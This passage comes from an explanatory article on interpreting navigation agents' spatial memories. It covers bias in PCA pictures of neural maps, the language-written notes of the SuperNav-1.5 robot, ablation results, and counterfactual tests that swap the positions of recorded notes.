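We don't know how strong this bias is in agents trained by reward, since these experiments used supervised networks and artificial features. Even with the bias, a PCA picture is still accurate about what it shows. A researcher can guard against the bias by reporting how much of the variance the picture covers and by also drawing the next three components. To test whether the agent needs the features in the picture, the researcher could remove the first three components from a trained agent's map just before each read. If the agent still found its way, it would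 not need the features that the colours showed.

### Maps written in words

Some newer agents write their memories in ordinary language, so researchers can read them without decoding. The robot in *SuperNav-1.5* builds a floor plan with its sensors, and a language model, GPT-5.6-terra, decides what to note on it. Each note has a name, a description, a list of facts and a position. The model can look up a note by name or search the text for a keyword, and a conventional planner then works out the route to the place the model chooses.

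Anyone can read such a memory, but the system attaches each note to the robot's position when the model last created or revised it, which is not necessarily where the object is. If the robot sees a printer from a doorway and the model makes a note of it, the note marks the doorway, much as a cell in the Neural Map marks the place where the agent stood. Revising the note from another room would move it to that room.

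Retrieval is also easier to observe than in a neural memory, because a lookup is a separate command that the researcher can record. The record may be incomplete, since the map given to the model already has markers for its notes. A lookup also doesn't show that the model acted on what it retrieved.

To measure what the notes contribute, the researchers sent the robot back into houses it had already explored, starting from a new position. Removing the notes lowered success from 82.5 to 77.5 per cent, a difference of two tasks out of 40, and path efficiency from 53.3 to 46.3 per cent. Without them, the robot also lost the command for travelling to a note's position, but it still had automatic descriptions of unvisited areas. In a larger comparison of 150 episodes, keeping the whole memory from the first visit raised success from 78 to 82 per cent and path efficiency from 43.6 to 50.2 per cent.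 The memory as a whole seems to shorten the robot's routes, but neither comparison shows whether a particular note led to a particular decision.

In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead varied the form of the memory. Their language-model agents explored simplified street maps from 15 cities, seeing only their immediate surroundings, and then answered questions about distances, directions and routes. Memories organised as a sequence or as a network of connected places made the agents much better at planning routes. How the agents explored made little difference to their answers. From examples of the models' written reasoning, Wei and colleagues conclude that a structured memory helps a model reconstruct the layout instead of guessing. The improvement in route planning is good evidence that the form of the memory matters, but the written reasoning, though readable, needs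 the same kind of test as a heat map.

That test is much easier when the memory is written in words. To change what EgoMap has stored about the sphere, a researcher has to find the right cells and work out which features to put there. In SuperNav-1.5, the researcher could swap the positions recorded for the printer and the stool, change nothing else, and ask the robot to find the printer. If it went first to the position originally recorded for the stool, the note would have determined its choice.

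The researcher would have to choose the note carefully, because a language model has already learned a lot about houses. If a note lists the kettle in the kitchen and the robot looks for it there, the robot might have done the same without the note. A note that lists the kettle in the bathroom would be a better test.
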